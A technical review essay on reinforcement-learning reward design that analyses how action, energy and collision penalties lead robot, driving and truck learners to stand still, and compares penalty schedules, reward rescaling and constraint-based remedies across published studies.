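The printed formula for the DeepMind Control penalty can't have produced these scores. It defines the auxiliary reward as minus the sum of the action sizes, which is never above zero. The task reward is at most 1, so at w = 0.5 no policy could average more than 0.5, but the table lists scores up to 0.92. The reported scores must be on a shifted scale, perhaps with 1 added to the auxiliary reward, as in the mobile robot's acceleration term. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of policies when all episodes have the same length.

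The formula is probably also missing a division by the number of actions, which Freitag and colleagues included in the earlier version. With the schedule, TD3 scored 0.86 on walker-walk, a task with six motors. Even with a perfect task reward, that score requires an auxiliary reward of at least 0.72. If the penalty were a plain sum, the six motors could use only 0.28 between them, or less than 5 per cent of full effort each. An average would allow each motor 28 per cent, which is much more plausible for walking.

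On this reading of the scale, it is possible to calculate what an idle policy would score. TD3 explores by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each action, which has an average size of about 0.08. A policy that otherwise does nothing, and earns nothing from the task, would score:

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.46

This is exactly what TD3 scored without the schedule on finger-spin and cheetah-run, with no variation between runs to two decimal places. SAC scored slightly lower, at 0.44 and 0.42, as expected from an idle policy with more randomness. The workshop paper's scores also fit an idle policy. They are totals over 1,000 steps without the shift, so an idle TD3 policy should score about −80 at a penalty weight of 1, and TD3 scored −80 on finger-spin and −77 on cheetah-run. The learners had almost certainly stopped moving on these tasks, rather than learned to do them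 weakly.

### What a higher full-weight return proves

On finger-spin, SAC scored 0.44 when it trained at full penalty weight from the start and 0.83 with the schedule, both measured with the same final reward. A policy that beats inaction therefore exists, and SAC learned inaction without the schedule because it failed to find that policy.

In terms of the one-variable model, the final penalty weight is below break-even on finger-spin, pulling a cube with a tool, walker-run and cheetah-run.

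Freitag and colleagues describe their schedule as a way to prevent "reward hacking", which usually means earning a high reward by means the designer didn't intend. The term doesn't fit these four tasks well, because the idle policies earned a low reward by the designer's own measure. The learner was failing to maximize the objective, not exploiting it. The term would suit a task on which inaction scored best.

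Conversely, where the score fell, as on finger-turn-easy, the scheduled learner missed a policy that ordinary training found. Success rates can't support either conclusion, because a policy may succeed more often but incur penalties that outweigh the reward from the extra successes. With TD3, for example, the mobile robot succeeded at least as often with the schedule but had a slightly lower average reward. Freitag and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the ordinary policy's smaller actions and slightly longer episodes.

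### When both methods fail

At w = 0.75, the arm's success rate ended near zero with and without the schedule. Both methods may have missed a better policy than keeping still, or training with the schedule may have found one and then lost it, so this result alone doesn't show that keeping still was the best policy.

Cheetah-run is an example of such a miss. Under TD3, both methods scored 0.46, the idle score. SAC with the schedule scored 0.62 under the same reward, so inaction was not optimal, though the TD3 results alone might have suggested it was.

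The workshop paper contains a more striking case, cartpole-swingup, in which a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright. SAC trained at a penalty weight of 1 scored −76 without the schedule and −79 with it, which look like inaction plus some noise. SAC trained with the schedule at a weight of 0.5 scored 725. Freitag and colleagues scored all these policies with one fixed weight, so the figures are comparable. One 2025 paper gives that weight as 0.5 and the other as 1, but this makes little difference. The task's maximum reward is 1,000, so a policy that scores 725 at a weight of 0.5 has at most 550 in penalties before weighting, and would score at least 450 at a weight of 1.

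The schedule therefore ended in inaction at a weight where a far better policy existed. All four of those runs had learned enough to trigger the switch, after about 84,000 steps on average. In that version, the switch raised the penalties to full weight in a single jump. Freitag and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a policy that succeeds in the first stage sometimes deteriorates in the second. In the one-variable model, this can happen below the break-even weight if the jump comes before the learner has passed the new barrier.

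For the arm at w = 0.75, a simple first test would be to take the policies that succeeded at 0.25 and rescore them with the heavier penalties, which needs no new training. If b is a policy's average task reward, the two scores are related by:

score at 0.75 = 3 × (score at 0.25) − 2b

With the schedule, SAC scored 0.29 at w = 0.25 on pulling a cube with a tool. At w = 0.75, the same policy would score 0.87 − 2b, where b is its task reward before the penalty. That score is negative if b is above 0.435. An arm that doesn't move incurs no penalty, so it would score about zero or better as long as the task reward doesn't go negative. This policy could therefore easily score worse than inaction at the heavier weight, although a slower and gentler policy might still score better than inaction.

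### A reward that favours not arriving

Freitag and colleagues blame the reward itself only in the case of the mobile robot. They normally leave the 10-point reward for arrival outside the schedule, so w doesn't change it. In an appendix, they made it part of the base reward, which halves it to 5 at w = 0.5, and SAC with the schedule learned the task less well. They conclude that the lower reward for arriving made a policy that only pursued the auxiliary terms score better, and they call the resulting reward ill-defined.

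Their evidence that the wrong behaviour was optimal is a set of training curves from three runs of each version. A direct test would compare the returns of a policy that arrives and one that doesn't, with the penalties at full weight.

The printed terms support the claim and suggest that the problem may start before the arrival reward is halved. At w = 0.5, a robot that drives smoothly at the right speed along its path earns up to 0.75 per step from the auxiliary terms. Arriving at step 100 ends the episode, so the robot gives up as many as 200 further steps of this reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value used in the 2025 papers, the lost reward is worth up to 23.8 at the start of the episode, compared with 3.7 for the full arrival reward and 1.8 for the halved one. A robot that could keep driving smoothly without arriving would earn more by doing so. Obstacles and the end of the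 path may make that hard, and real policies earn much less than 0.75 per step, but the gap shows how little the arrival reward contributes.

A stationary robot loses almost the whole speed term and earns only about 0.26 per step by the same formulas, so standing still doesn't compete with the task here. The robot could instead circle near its path at a steady speed, since the penalty applies to acceleration and not to turning itself. Penalty terms can distract a learner from its task in ways other than inaction if some of them reward a particular kind of movement.

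In the earlier version of the task, Freitag and colleagues deliberately chose the balance between the reward for arriving and the auxiliary terms. Arriving earned 100, and each of three auxiliary terms ranged from −0.1 to 0.1 per step. Ignoring the discount, a 200-step trip that satisfies every preference earns 100 + 60 = 160, slightly more than the 150 for satisfying every preference for 500 steps without arriving. But a 200-step trip that breaks every preference earns 100 − 60 = 40, far less than the agent could earn without arriving.

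They calculated that every arrival would score higher than every failure to arrive only if each auxiliary weight were below 1/30, a third of the weight they used. They rejected weights that low because the learner would probably ignore the auxiliary terms. They therefore deliberately kept a reward that scores a clumsy arrival below a failure that does well on the auxiliary terms, even though a learner can only arrive clumsily at first. The schedule still raised both the success rate and the full reward in that version, which shows that the ordinary learner was missing a better policy there too.

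### Switching, annealing and the replay buffer

Freitag and colleagues tested the parts of the schedule separately on five tasks: finger-spin, walker-run, reacher-easy, fish-swim and pulling a cube with a tool.

The exact time of the switch mattered little once SAC had learned the task. Fixed switches after 500,000 or 1 million steps did about as well as the plateau test. A switch after 250,000 steps did worse, but still clearly better than training at full weight from the start.

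They also tried two tests based on thresholds. One triggered the switch when the task reward reached 0.5, and the other when the policy was choosing actions that the learner's own value estimate rated highly enough. These two had the highest task rewards because the policy never reached either threshold on fish-swim, so the penalties never came on and it kept training for the task alone.

The workshop paper shows how much that can lower the full-weight return. It used the value-based threshold throughout, and no SAC run on fish-swim switched at either penalty weight. At a weight of 1, those runs scored −262, against −65 for ordinary training. On finger-turn-easy at the same weight, the switch came on average after 1.6 million of the 2 million steps, which left little time to adapt to the penalties, and the score fell from 293 to 11. The later plateau test does not need a separate threshold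 for each task, but it does require a run to beat a random policy. A stalled run can still fail that requirement and would then train without penalties to the end.

The speed of the transition also made little difference. Freitag and colleagues compared an instant change with straight and curved ramps of 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps. All performed similarly, though longer ramps did slightly better. The one-variable model would predict this for any learner already well past the barrier when the penalties arrive. The early switch at 250,000 steps probably did worse because some learners hadn't got that far.

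Tests of what carries the skill from one stage to the next gave less consistent results. In the 2026 study, Freitag and colleagues erased either the learner's networks or its replay buffer at the switch, using SAC on finger-spin and on pulling a cube with a tool, with two runs each. When they erased the networks, performance dropped sharply but soon recovered and ended at about the same level. Erasing the buffer made training more erratic but also had little effect on the final result. They call both parts vital, but these results support only the claim that keeping them makes training more stable.

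In the 2025 results, by contrast, erasing the networks substantially reduced TD3's final performance on three control tasks after an instant switch, while erasing the buffer had little effect. On the mobile robot, erasing the buffer substantially reduced performance. The ramp may explain part of the difference. With a gradual change, a new network has time to relearn the task while the penalties are still low, but with an instant change it faces the full penalties before it has any skill. If so, the buffer full of successful episodes was not enough by itself to keep TD3 from learning inaction.

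Freitag and colleagues also tested whether the first stage should leave out every auxiliary term. In runs of 300,000 steps with the mobile robot, adding back any one of the three terms, including the one that rewards driving at a sensible speed, made the task harder to learn and lowered the success rate.

### Three runs per method

Changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, can greatly change an algorithm's results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten TRPO runs on a simulated cheetah that differed only in their seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, gives guidelines for choosing the number of runs according to the risk of error a researcher will accept. *Position*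 (2024) estimates that reliable confidence intervals for comparing algorithms across many tasks would take at least 20 to 50 times more computation.

Three runs per method are too few to distinguish small differences reliably. If the schedule had no effect, all three scheduled runs would still beat all three ordinary ones one time in 20, because there are 20 equally likely ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. Over 34 comparisons, that would happen by chance between one and two times on average.

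The losses are the least certain results. TD3's average score on fish-swim fell from 0.51 to 0.38, but the scheduled runs had a standard deviation of 0.22. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.13 would produce that lower average and standard deviation, so a single bad run could account for the whole decline. SAC's fall from 0.71 to 0.65 on finger-turn-easy is only slightly larger than the spread within each group. It is somewhat more credible because TD3's score fell by a similar amount and SAC's also fell in the workshop paper.

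The gain on finger-spin is too large and consistent to be luck. Across the workshop paper and the 2026 study, 22 runs trained with full penalties from the start, using two algorithms and several weights, and all scored close to an idle policy. The scheduled runs scored far higher in every one of those settings. For the roughly 13 tasks where the difference is a few hundredths, the study doesn't establish whether the schedule helps or harms.

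## Driving: collision penalties, idling and a schedule that did little

For a self-driving car, the main contact penalty is for crashing. A parked car never incurs it, so a learner that drives badly can raise its return by not driving at all. Designers can also compare the crash weight with statistics on how often people crash, but they have no such data for the weights on torque or joint speed.

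### The break-even distance

Suppose a reward adds 1 point per kilometre driven and subtracts 100 for a crash, while a parked car scores 0. A driver who averages d kilometres between crashes nets d − 100 points per crash, so driving scores better than parking only if d is above 100, the break-even distance. A beginner who crashes every kilometre loses 99 points per kilometre and would score higher by staying parked. So would a driver who crashes every 50 kilometres, who is fifty times safer but still loses 1 point per kilometre. A driver who crashes every 1,000 kilometres earns 0.9 points per kilometre.

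This reward is not necessarily wrong. If one crash really is as bad as 100 kilometres of travel are good, the designer would also want the beginner to stay off the road. Parking is then the right choice at the beginner's level of skill, but it is not the best policy, because a driver who crashes once in 1,000 kilometres scores higher. A learner that parks gets no practice, so it never becomes that driver. In a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody, the designer may want the learner to get the practice that the correct penalty discourages.

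A penalty schedule multiplies the penalty of 100 by a factor k, which moves the break-even distance between crashes to 100k kilometres. k has to start below 0.01 for the beginner to gain anything by driving. Once the driver manages 20 kilometres between crashes, k can rise to just under 0.2. If k reaches 1 before the driver manages more than 100 kilometres between crashes, parking becomes the better choice again.

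### Nine published rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran this test on published work. They reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of the rewards in detail, mostly with help from the people who designed them. A collision appeared impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine rewards to test.

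Undiscounted returns were estimated under each of nine reward functions for a car that completes its route, a car that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. Under seven of the nine, crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked.

One of the seven, from 2018, adds the car's speed in kilometres per hour to the reward every tenth of a second and subtracts 100 points for hitting another vehicle. At 60 kilometres per hour the car earns 36,000 points per kilometre, so the crash penalty cancels the reward for about 3 metres of driving. In the example above, a 100-point penalty cancelled the reward for 100 kilometres. The reward published with the CARLA driving simulator in 2017 adds 1 point per metre and subtracts crash damage, measured from 0 to 1, multiplied by 0.00002.

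Completing the route scores higher than crashing under all nine rewards, because a crash ends the trip and the car loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. The fault appears only in the comparison with not driving. One of the seven comes from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should judge it by the standards of real roads.

For the two rewards that rank parking above a certain crash, they calculated how much risk of crashing would make driving and parking equally good:

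G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return of a trip and p is the share of trips that succeed. The distance per crash is then the length of p/(1 − p) completed trips plus half of an unfinished one.

Of the two rewards, the one for driving slowly through crowds encourages more caution. It subtracts 1 point per second, a little for accelerating, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. A successful 40-metre trip takes 29.6 seconds and returns −31. Waiting for the full 120 seconds returns −120, and crashing halfway at average speed returns about −2,342. The appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed, but the published result follows from the full penalty. Driving and waiting have the same expected return when one trip in 26 ends in a crash, which is one crash per 1.02 kilometres. Under the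 other reward, for crossing intersections, they are equal when one crossing in six ends in a crash, which is one crash per 0.11 kilometres.

Both distances depend on how much waiting lowers the return. In the crowd task even a perfect trip has a negative return, so if a parked car had a return of 0, no driver could beat it, however safe. With a time limit of 60 seconds instead of 120, the break-even distance would be about 3.2 kilometres.

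Such changes matter little compared with the gap between the safety these rewards require and that of human drivers. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the police-reported rate for all drivers of that age by 37. This gives roughly 2,000 kilometres per crash for the drunk teenager and 75,000 for the average driver of the same age. None of the nine rewards requires a car to be safer than the drunk teenager for driving to score better than staying idle. Under the crowd reward, the strictest of them, driving would still score better for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. A reward of 1 point per kilometre would need a crash penalty of about 75,000 points to require even the safety of the average driver of that age.

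### Why the crash penalties are low

Eight teams described their design process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Knox and colleagues conclude that low collision penalties, together with extra rewards for helpful behaviour, partly addressed the difficulty of exploration in the work they reviewed. They don't report that the designers kept the penalties low to stop their cars from idling, and the effect on exploration doesn't establish that motive.

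One objection to the test is that, under a heavy penalty, a learner could "correctly learn that its current policy is not safe enough for driving" and get stuck not moving. Knox and colleagues accept that this could happen but don't think it justifies a lenient reward. They regard the reward as part of the task, which shouldn't change with the learner's skill. They suggest that a designer could instead start from a better policy, or use a temporary schedule in which the crash weight begins small and rises to its true value as the driving improves.

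Knox and colleagues add that such a schedule leaves the best policy unchanged once it ends. The final reward does rank the same policy best, but the learner may still finish with a worse one, as in the one-variable model. They did not test the schedule.

### A truck reward in euros

They also suggest expressing every term in money, so that a designer can add the terms without choosing weights. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) tried something close to this in *Tactical decision making for autonomous trucks by deep reinforcement learning*, but counted only the truck operator's costs and income.

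The simulated truck has to drive 2,200 metres of highway among 15 cars. About once a second, the policy adjusts the truck's desired speed, adjusts its gap to the vehicle ahead or starts a lane change. Conventional control software carries out the manoeuvre. An episode ends when the truck arrives, crashes or leaves the road, or after 500 decisions.

| Reward term | Amount |
|---|---|
| Electricity | −€0.50 per kilowatt-hour |
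| Driver | −€50 per hour |
| Collision, near collision or leaving the road | −€1,000 each |
| Arrival | +€2.78 |

The arrival payment is based on an ideal trip of 100 seconds at 22 metres per second. This trip costs €0.93 in electricity and €1.39 in the driver's time, and a 20 per cent profit brings the payment to €2.78. A perfect trip therefore earns a profit of 46 cents, while a crash carries a penalty of €1,000. That penalty covers only the owner's share of an insurance claim, not the full harm of an accident.

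A truck that stands still safely for 500 seconds costs €6.94 in wages. By the formula above, driving scores better than standing still only if the truck covers more than about 300 kilometres per crash, assuming all its other trips are perfect. If the operator could turn the job down at no cost, the threshold would be about 4,700 kilometres.

Trained with PPO on this reward, the truck learned to drive slowly, averaging 2.14 metres per second. It ran out of time on 91.3 per cent of test trips and arrived on 2.5 per cent. Pathare and colleagues attribute this to the small profit and large penalties, which left the truck little incentive to do anything except avoid danger. When they cut the penalties to a tenth and multiplied the arrival payment by 20, the truck arrived on 99.2 per cent of trips.

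In a preprint with the same title, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024) had kept the penalties at €1,000 and multiplied the arrival payment by 36, which gave 98.8 per cent. Both versions also include a setting that isolates the effect of the crash penalty. With the arrival payment multiplied by ten, the truck arrived on 68.2 per cent of trips when penalties were €100 and on 1 per cent when they were €1,000. Lower penalties weren't enough by themselves, since the truck arrived on only 2.2 per cent of trips with €100 penalties and the ordinary payment.

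Crawling was not the best available policy under the original euro values. The crawling truck's operating costs, arrival payments and crash penalties add up to about −€69 per trip, mostly because it crashed or left the road on 6.2 per cent of trips. The truck trained with penalties at a tenth and the arrival payment at 20 times comes to about −€9 per trip at the original values. Both sums leave out near collisions, which Pathare and colleagues don't count separately. Unless including them would reverse the €60 gap, ordinary training missed a much better policy, which left room for a schedule to improve on it.

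Even −€9 is slightly worse than the −€6.94 for standing still safely. The better truck crashed or left the road about once in 275 kilometres, and one crash fewer in 500 trips would close the gap. At that level of skill, the euro reward gives no clear reason to drive. Giving arrival more weight than its actual monetary value produced a useful truck. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) have since written in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks* that combining such aims into a single number often obscures the trade-offs between them.

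### Three stages, with the crash penalty first

Pathare and colleagues also tried a curriculum with the reward in unweighted euros. For the first 700,000 steps, the reward contained only the driver's wages and the €1,000 penalties. They added the cost of electricity for the next 500,000 steps and the arrival payment for the last 500,000. The comparison runs used the full reward for all 1.7 million steps.

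They then repeated both versions with "normalized costs", dividing the wages and electricity for each step by the metres travelled in it. The table gives averages over five trained trucks.

| Training | Arrived | Crashed or left the road | Ran out of time | Average speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain euros, after stage 1 | 44.8% | 13.5% | 41.8% | 11.4 |
| Plain euros, after stage 2 | 10.4% | 8.8% | 80.9% | 3.8 |
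| Plain euros, after stage 3 | 7.2% | 9.6% | 83.3% | 3.0 |
| Plain euros, no stages | 2.5% | 6.2% | 91.3% | 2.1 |
| Normalized, after stage 1 | 57.5% | 8.3% | 34.3% | 12.3 |
| Normalized, after stage 2 | 49.2% | 4.5% | 46.4% | 10.4 |
| Normalized, after stage 3 | 73.5% | 2.9% | 23.6% | 14.2 |
| Normalized, no stages | 73.3% | 3.5% | 23.3% | 14.4 |

Freitag and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the truck study, summarize it as finding reward curricula "largely ineffective". This agrees with the study's own conclusion that the curriculum had no particular advantage. With normalized costs, the stages raised arrivals by a quarter of a percentage point. With plain euros, the staged truck arrived nearly three times as often but also crashed more. The same calculation as before gives it about −€102 per trip, against −€69 without stages.

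However, the result is weak evidence about penalty schedules. Unlike the two-stage method of Freitag and colleagues, the truck's curriculum applied the heaviest penalties at full weight from the start and added the payment for finishing the job only in the last stage. The only penalty it delayed was the electricity cost, which is less than a euro on an ideal trip. Until the last stage, the main incentive to keep moving was the lower wage cost of a quicker trip.

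### Why the stages made little difference

The curriculum added so little with normalized costs, on the best-supported explanation, because the truck trained without stages was mostly not stuck. Dividing by distance had already changed the objective. It cuts the cost of an ideal trip from €2.32 to about 11 cents, leaves the cost of crawling at 1 metre per second unchanged, and raises the cost of anything slower. Some trucks may still have been stuck. The figures are averages of five, so the 23 per cent of trips that ran out of time could come from one truck that crawled and four that drove well.

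That explanation can't apply to the reward in plain euros, where the truck trained without stages crawled and had plenty of room to improve. Here the stages seem to have made matters worse, because the second one favours stopping. Training used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which reduces the wages for a truck that stands still for a whole episode to €1.38. With the same discounting, an ideal trip costs €1.47, of which €0.88 is wages and €0.59 is electricity. So without an arrival payment, even a truck that never crashes does slightly better by standing still. In the first stage, which didn't charge for electricity, the ideal trip was 50 cents cheaper than standing still.

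The measured speeds fit this calculation, since the truck slowed from 11.4 to 3.8 metres per second during the second stage. The arrival payment then once again made the ideal trip better than standing still, by about 93 cents, but the truck slowed further. In the one-variable model too, a learner that has stopped does not start again just because conditions improve. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the truck might have slowed under the crash penalties anyway. A run that went straight from the first stage to the third would help show whether the second stage was responsible.

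Unequal tuning is the explanation with the least support. Both versions used the same algorithm, settings and total number of steps. Pathare and colleagues introduced the normalized costs after seeing the staged truck slow down, so the redesign was, if anything, a response to the curriculum's problems. However, the staged truck trained with the full reward for only 500,000 steps. The bonus for random actions also shrank during training, from 0.01 to 0.001. If it did not restart with each stage, little exploration remained by the time the arrival payment was added.

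A penalty schedule for this truck would include the arrival payment from the first step and raise the penalties from a low value to €1,000. The starting value would probably have to be well under €100, since the truck still crawled at €100 with the ordinary payment. Pathare and colleagues did not train a truck with such a schedule. Even if the schedule got the truck moving, the truck would have to drive at least 300 kilometres per crash by the time the penalties reached €1,000, or standing still would again score higher.

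## Remedies without a penalty schedule

Pathare and colleagues got their truck to drive by changing the reward for arriving and the penalty for crashing, without changing when the penalties applied. Some designers of walking robots have similarly made standing still less rewarding, while others have removed penalties from the reward sum and turned them into constraints.

### Lowering the reward for standing

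*Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong et al., 2019) collects leading entries to a 2018 challenge in which 425 teams tried to control a simulated human skeleton with a prosthetic leg. In the final round, the skeleton had to follow a changing speed and direction. The reward for each step was 10 points, minus the squared velocity error and 0.001 times the sum of the squared muscle activations. An episode ended after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the pelvis dropped below 60 centimetres.

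The effort penalty can hardly have caused inaction here, since full activation of all 19 muscles subtracts only 0.019 per step. The 10 points per step for staying up are a more likely cause. At the starting command of 1.25 metres per second, a skeleton that stands still has a squared error of 1.56, so it earns 8.44 per step, or about 8,440 over a full episode. A skeleton that walks perfectly but falls before step 844 scores less.

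Mattias Ljungström, whose entry came fourth, found that his agents learned to stand still, so he multiplied the velocity penalty by 8 and capped it at 12. With this change, at a commanded speed of 1.25 metres per second, standing still earns 10 − 12 = −2 per step, while moving at the right speed still earns 10. The gap grew from 1.56 points to 12. Standing still continues to earn a positive reward when the commanded speed is below about 1.1 metres per second.

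Ljungström's final agent averaged 9,939 under the official reward, far more than an agent could earn by standing, so the early agents had missed a better policy. He reports no run that isolates the effect of the change. He also added penalties for stiff knees, crossed legs and facing the wrong way, and thought that they sped up learning but probably limited exploration. A negative reward for standing also creates an incentive to fall over, because falling stops the loss.

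The third-placed team kept the error term but subtracted 8 from each step's reward and divided the result by 10. Standing then earns about 0.04 per step and perfect walking 0.2, so a perfect walker needs to stay up for 219 steps, down from 844, to earn more than an agent that stands for the full episode. The sixth-placed team started with a reward that gives zero for standing at any commanded speed, then switched after seven hours to one that subtracts a point unless tracking is very accurate. In its tests this raised the average score from 8,355 to 9,098 and cut falls from 36 to 21 per cent of episodes, though the confidence intervals for the scores overlap slightly. Its baseline, without these changes or the team's extra input features, scored 4,041, less than half of what standing for a full episode would earn.

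### The same reward with a different learner

*Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation* (Akimov, 2019) describes the same problem in the following year's challenge, where a skeleton with two healthy legs had to follow a map of target velocities. Early in training, the agents did not move, so Akimov added a bonus for pelvis speed in any direction.

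He also changed how the learner estimates value. SAC normally trains a network to predict the total future reward as a single number. Akimov's network predicts a separate total for each reward term, such as the speed bonus and the effort penalty, and the program adds these predictions using the same weights as the reward. The objective stays the same, but the network no longer has to separate a gain in speed from a simultaneous increase in the effort penalty.

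Both learners had the speed bonus. The ordinary learner stood with minimal effort for about 30 hours before it began to walk. The learner with separate predictions moved from the start and levelled off at a reward of about 160, compared with 140 for the ordinary learner. The comparison seems to rest on one agent of each kind, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The ordinary learner eventually found a better policy than standing without any change in the weights, so its long period of standing was another failure of search.

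### Why a robot waited until the last moment

Robots can also learn to stand still for only part of an episode. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2022) trained the ANYmal robot to reach a point 1 to 5 metres away within 6 seconds. The task reward comes only in the last second and is proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d is the remaining distance. Penalties for torque, collisions, abrupt actions and accelerations of the joints and feet apply throughout.

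The policy learned to wait, then run to the target at the end. It did so because the arrival reward comes at the same time however early the robot sets off, while discounting makes the penalties for walking count for less the later they occur.

Suppose the target is 2 metres away and the imagined robot still has a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 time steps per second. It could walk steadily for the first four seconds, or stand for four seconds and then dash for one. With penalties discounted from the start of the episode, the dash would look worse than the walk only if it incurred more than 16 times as much extra penalty per time step, which is four times as much in total.

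Rudin and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 1 per step, scaled by a small weight, whenever the robot moves slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from its target. The robot can still rest once it has arrived. However, a robot that creeps along at 0.11 metres per second avoids the penalty. Removing the discount would address the cause of the inaction, but they write that PPO needs a discount factor below 1 for stability.

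They also added a temporary bonus for moving toward the target at any speed, and removed it once the task reward reached half its maximum. This is a schedule on the task side. The bonus rewards even slight movement in the right direction, which removes the flat stretch near standing that creates the trap in the one-variable model.

Rudin and colleagues argue that a robot rewarded only for its final position does not have to trade its task against the penalties, because it can choose any gait that gets it there in time. But a robot that stays 2 metres from the target still collects a fifth of the maximum task reward, so staying put scores higher if the penalties for the trip exceed the other four fifths.

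In simulation, ANYmal trained with this method could climb stair steps up to 40 centimetres high with 95 per cent success, compared with 22 centimetres for a policy trained to track a speed. The widest gap it could cross rose from 15 centimetres to 1.2 metres. Training was less stable, and a change of random seed could make a run fail. No test measured the effect of the stalling penalty separately from the rest of the method.

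### Saving energy without giving up speed

A constraint replaces a trade-off with a requirement. One way to use it is to require full task performance and minimize energy within that requirement, which Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, did for the Unitree Go1. They adapted a method called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, or EIPO. If J is a policy's discounted task reward and F its discounted energy use, the objective is:

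minimize F(π) subject to J(π) = max J(π′)

The maximum on the right is the best task reward that any policy π′ can get. Nobody knows it in advance, so EIPO trains two policies side by side. The policy π′ learns from the task reward alone and serves as the benchmark. The policy π, which the robot will use, maximizes:

α × J(π) − F(π)

After each iteration, the program compares their task rewards and adjusts the multiplier α:

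α ← max(0, α + η × [J(π′) − J(π)])

Here η is a step size. If π falls behind the benchmark, α rises and the task counts for more. If π catches up and overtakes it, α falls and energy counts for more. (The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, which would lower α just when π falls behind. The version here follows from its objective.)

Dividing the second formula by α gives J − F/α, so 1/α acts as a penalty factor, which EIPO changes throughout training. EIPO resembles the performance-driven schedules for walking robots, except that it measures success against a rival policy instead of a number that the designer picks.

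Mahankali and colleagues compared EIPO with PPO at nine fixed energy weights, from 0 to 0.02, with three runs of each. The simulated task was to run straight ahead as fast as possible.

| Training | Peak speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| EIPO | 2.86 |
| PPO, no energy penalty | 2.12 |
| PPO, energy weights from 0.0001 to 0.02 | 1.37 to 1.64 |

None of the PPO policies stood still, even at the heaviest weight, so the study is about over-strong penalties rather than inaction. Surprisingly, EIPO also beat PPO trained without any energy penalty. PPO must have missed faster gaits even when nothing penalized them. The constraint can't explain the result, because the best policy for speed alone is by definition at least as good at the task as any policy that also saves energy.

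The fixed-weight results support the same conclusion. For optimal policies, raising the energy weight can never increase the task reward, yet PPO reached a higher peak speed at a weight of 0.001 (1.64) than at 0.0002 (1.49). If peak speed is a fair proxy for the task reward, some of these policies were not optimal for their weights.

Mahankali and colleagues suggest that EIPO gains from adapting the energy weight, which PPO holds constant. They don't test PPO with a simple penalty schedule, which would show whether changing the weight is enough without the constraint. EIPO also collects data with two policies in every iteration, and they don't say whether PPO received as much data in total.

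On the physical robot, the EIPO policy reached about 2.5 metres per second and was still accelerating when the measurement ended. A PPO policy with an energy weight of 0.01 reached about 1.5 metres per second. The faster PPO policies, trained without an energy penalty, looked too dangerous in simulation to try on the robot.

The method doesn't remove all hand-tuning. Mahankali and colleagues started the energy weight at 0.005 on flat ground but at 0.0002 for rough ground and for maximum speed. The objective also gives the task absolute priority, so taken literally it would justify any increase in energy use for another centimetre per second. A designer who would give up a little speed for a much longer battery life would have to relax the constraint, and would again have to judge the trade-off when choosing how much to relax it.

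### Eleven limits and three weights

Another approach is to limit the penalized quantities directly. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) did this for six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas. They kept three weighted terms, for command following, torque and action smoothness, and turned the rest into eleven constraints.

Six of these limit how often something undesirable happens. They cover joint angle, joint speed, joint torque, body contact, the height and tilt of the body, and departures from a set rhythm of footfalls. Most of them allow violations at most 2.5 per cent of the time. The other five limit averages, such as the speed of slipping feet, how high the feet lift and how far the motion departs from left-right symmetry.

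The learner maximizes the reward plus a logarithmic barrier for each constraint:

J + Σ log(d − C) / t

Here C is the robot's current cost on a constraint, d is the limit, and t is a constant, set to 100. The barrier has almost no effect far inside the limit, but its push doubles each time the remaining margin halves.

The logarithm is undefined once C exceeds d, and an untrained robot exceeds many limits. Kim and colleagues therefore loosen each limit to fit the current policy, setting it to the larger of the intended d and C + 0.02d. For example, if a robot has forbidden contacts 40 per cent of the time and the intended limit is 2.5 per cent, the temporary limit is 40.05 per cent. When the robot improves to 30 per cent, the limit drops to 30.05 per cent. The limits tighten as the robot learns, so this method also contains a schedule driven by performance, although the designer doesn't have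 to time it.

Two of the constraints also rule out standing still. In a trot, each foot should be off the ground for half of the cycle, so a robot that keeps all four feet down breaks the set rhythm 50 per cent of the time, twice the 25 per cent limit. It also fails the minimum foot height, which is 7 centimetres for the larger quadrupeds. Kim and colleagues don't test how much these two constraints help to get the robots moving.

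Researchers trained controllers for robots weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. Of the three weights, they changed only the torque weight, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.03. Several limits also changed with body size, and for Atlas they set the hip range by hand after watching videos of the robot. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo, their reference quadruped, violations of the joint angle, speed and torque limits stayed below 1 per cent.

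For comparison, they tuned an ordinary twelve-term reward on Raibo, then applied both methods to ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy, with no retuning except an automatic correction for mass. The constrained version transferred much better than the twelve-term reward, which produced a robot that followed commands poorly and held its hips far from the intended posture.

On Raibo, constraints did not improve how well the robot followed commands. The average error was 0.359 with the twelve-term reward and 0.498 with constraints. When the constrained version used the same kind of tracking curve as the twelve-term reward, its error was 0.367. Constraints did reduce the work needed to reach similar performance on another robot.

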